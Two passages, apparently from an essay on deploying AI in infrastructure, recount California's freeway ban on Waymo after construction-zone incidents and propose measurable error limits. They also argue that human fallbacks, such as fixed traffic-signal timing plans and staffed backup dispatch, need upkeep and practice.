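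The return didn't last. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on a Californian freeway, and six days later the state banned Waymo from its freeways (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, but continued on surface streets. California will lift the ban once the company shows that its corrections work (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). A numerical limit would make that condition clearer. If the limit were 1 wrong entry in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 realistic encounters without an error to show that it met the limit, most of them in simulation or with a specialist at the wheel.

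A fallback also has to remain usable, which takes staff and practice. Grid operators should work some shifts without the AI's suggestions, and lift technicians need to know how to run the conventional dispatcher. A robotaxi company needs enough drivers to collect its cars. A city should run each junction on its fixed timing plan for a day every few months and update the plan as traffic changes. If updating one plan takes a day a year, 200 junctions need roughly one full-time engineer. That job will look unnecessary while the learned controller works well, but if the city cuts it, the timing plans will no longer match the traffic within a few years.
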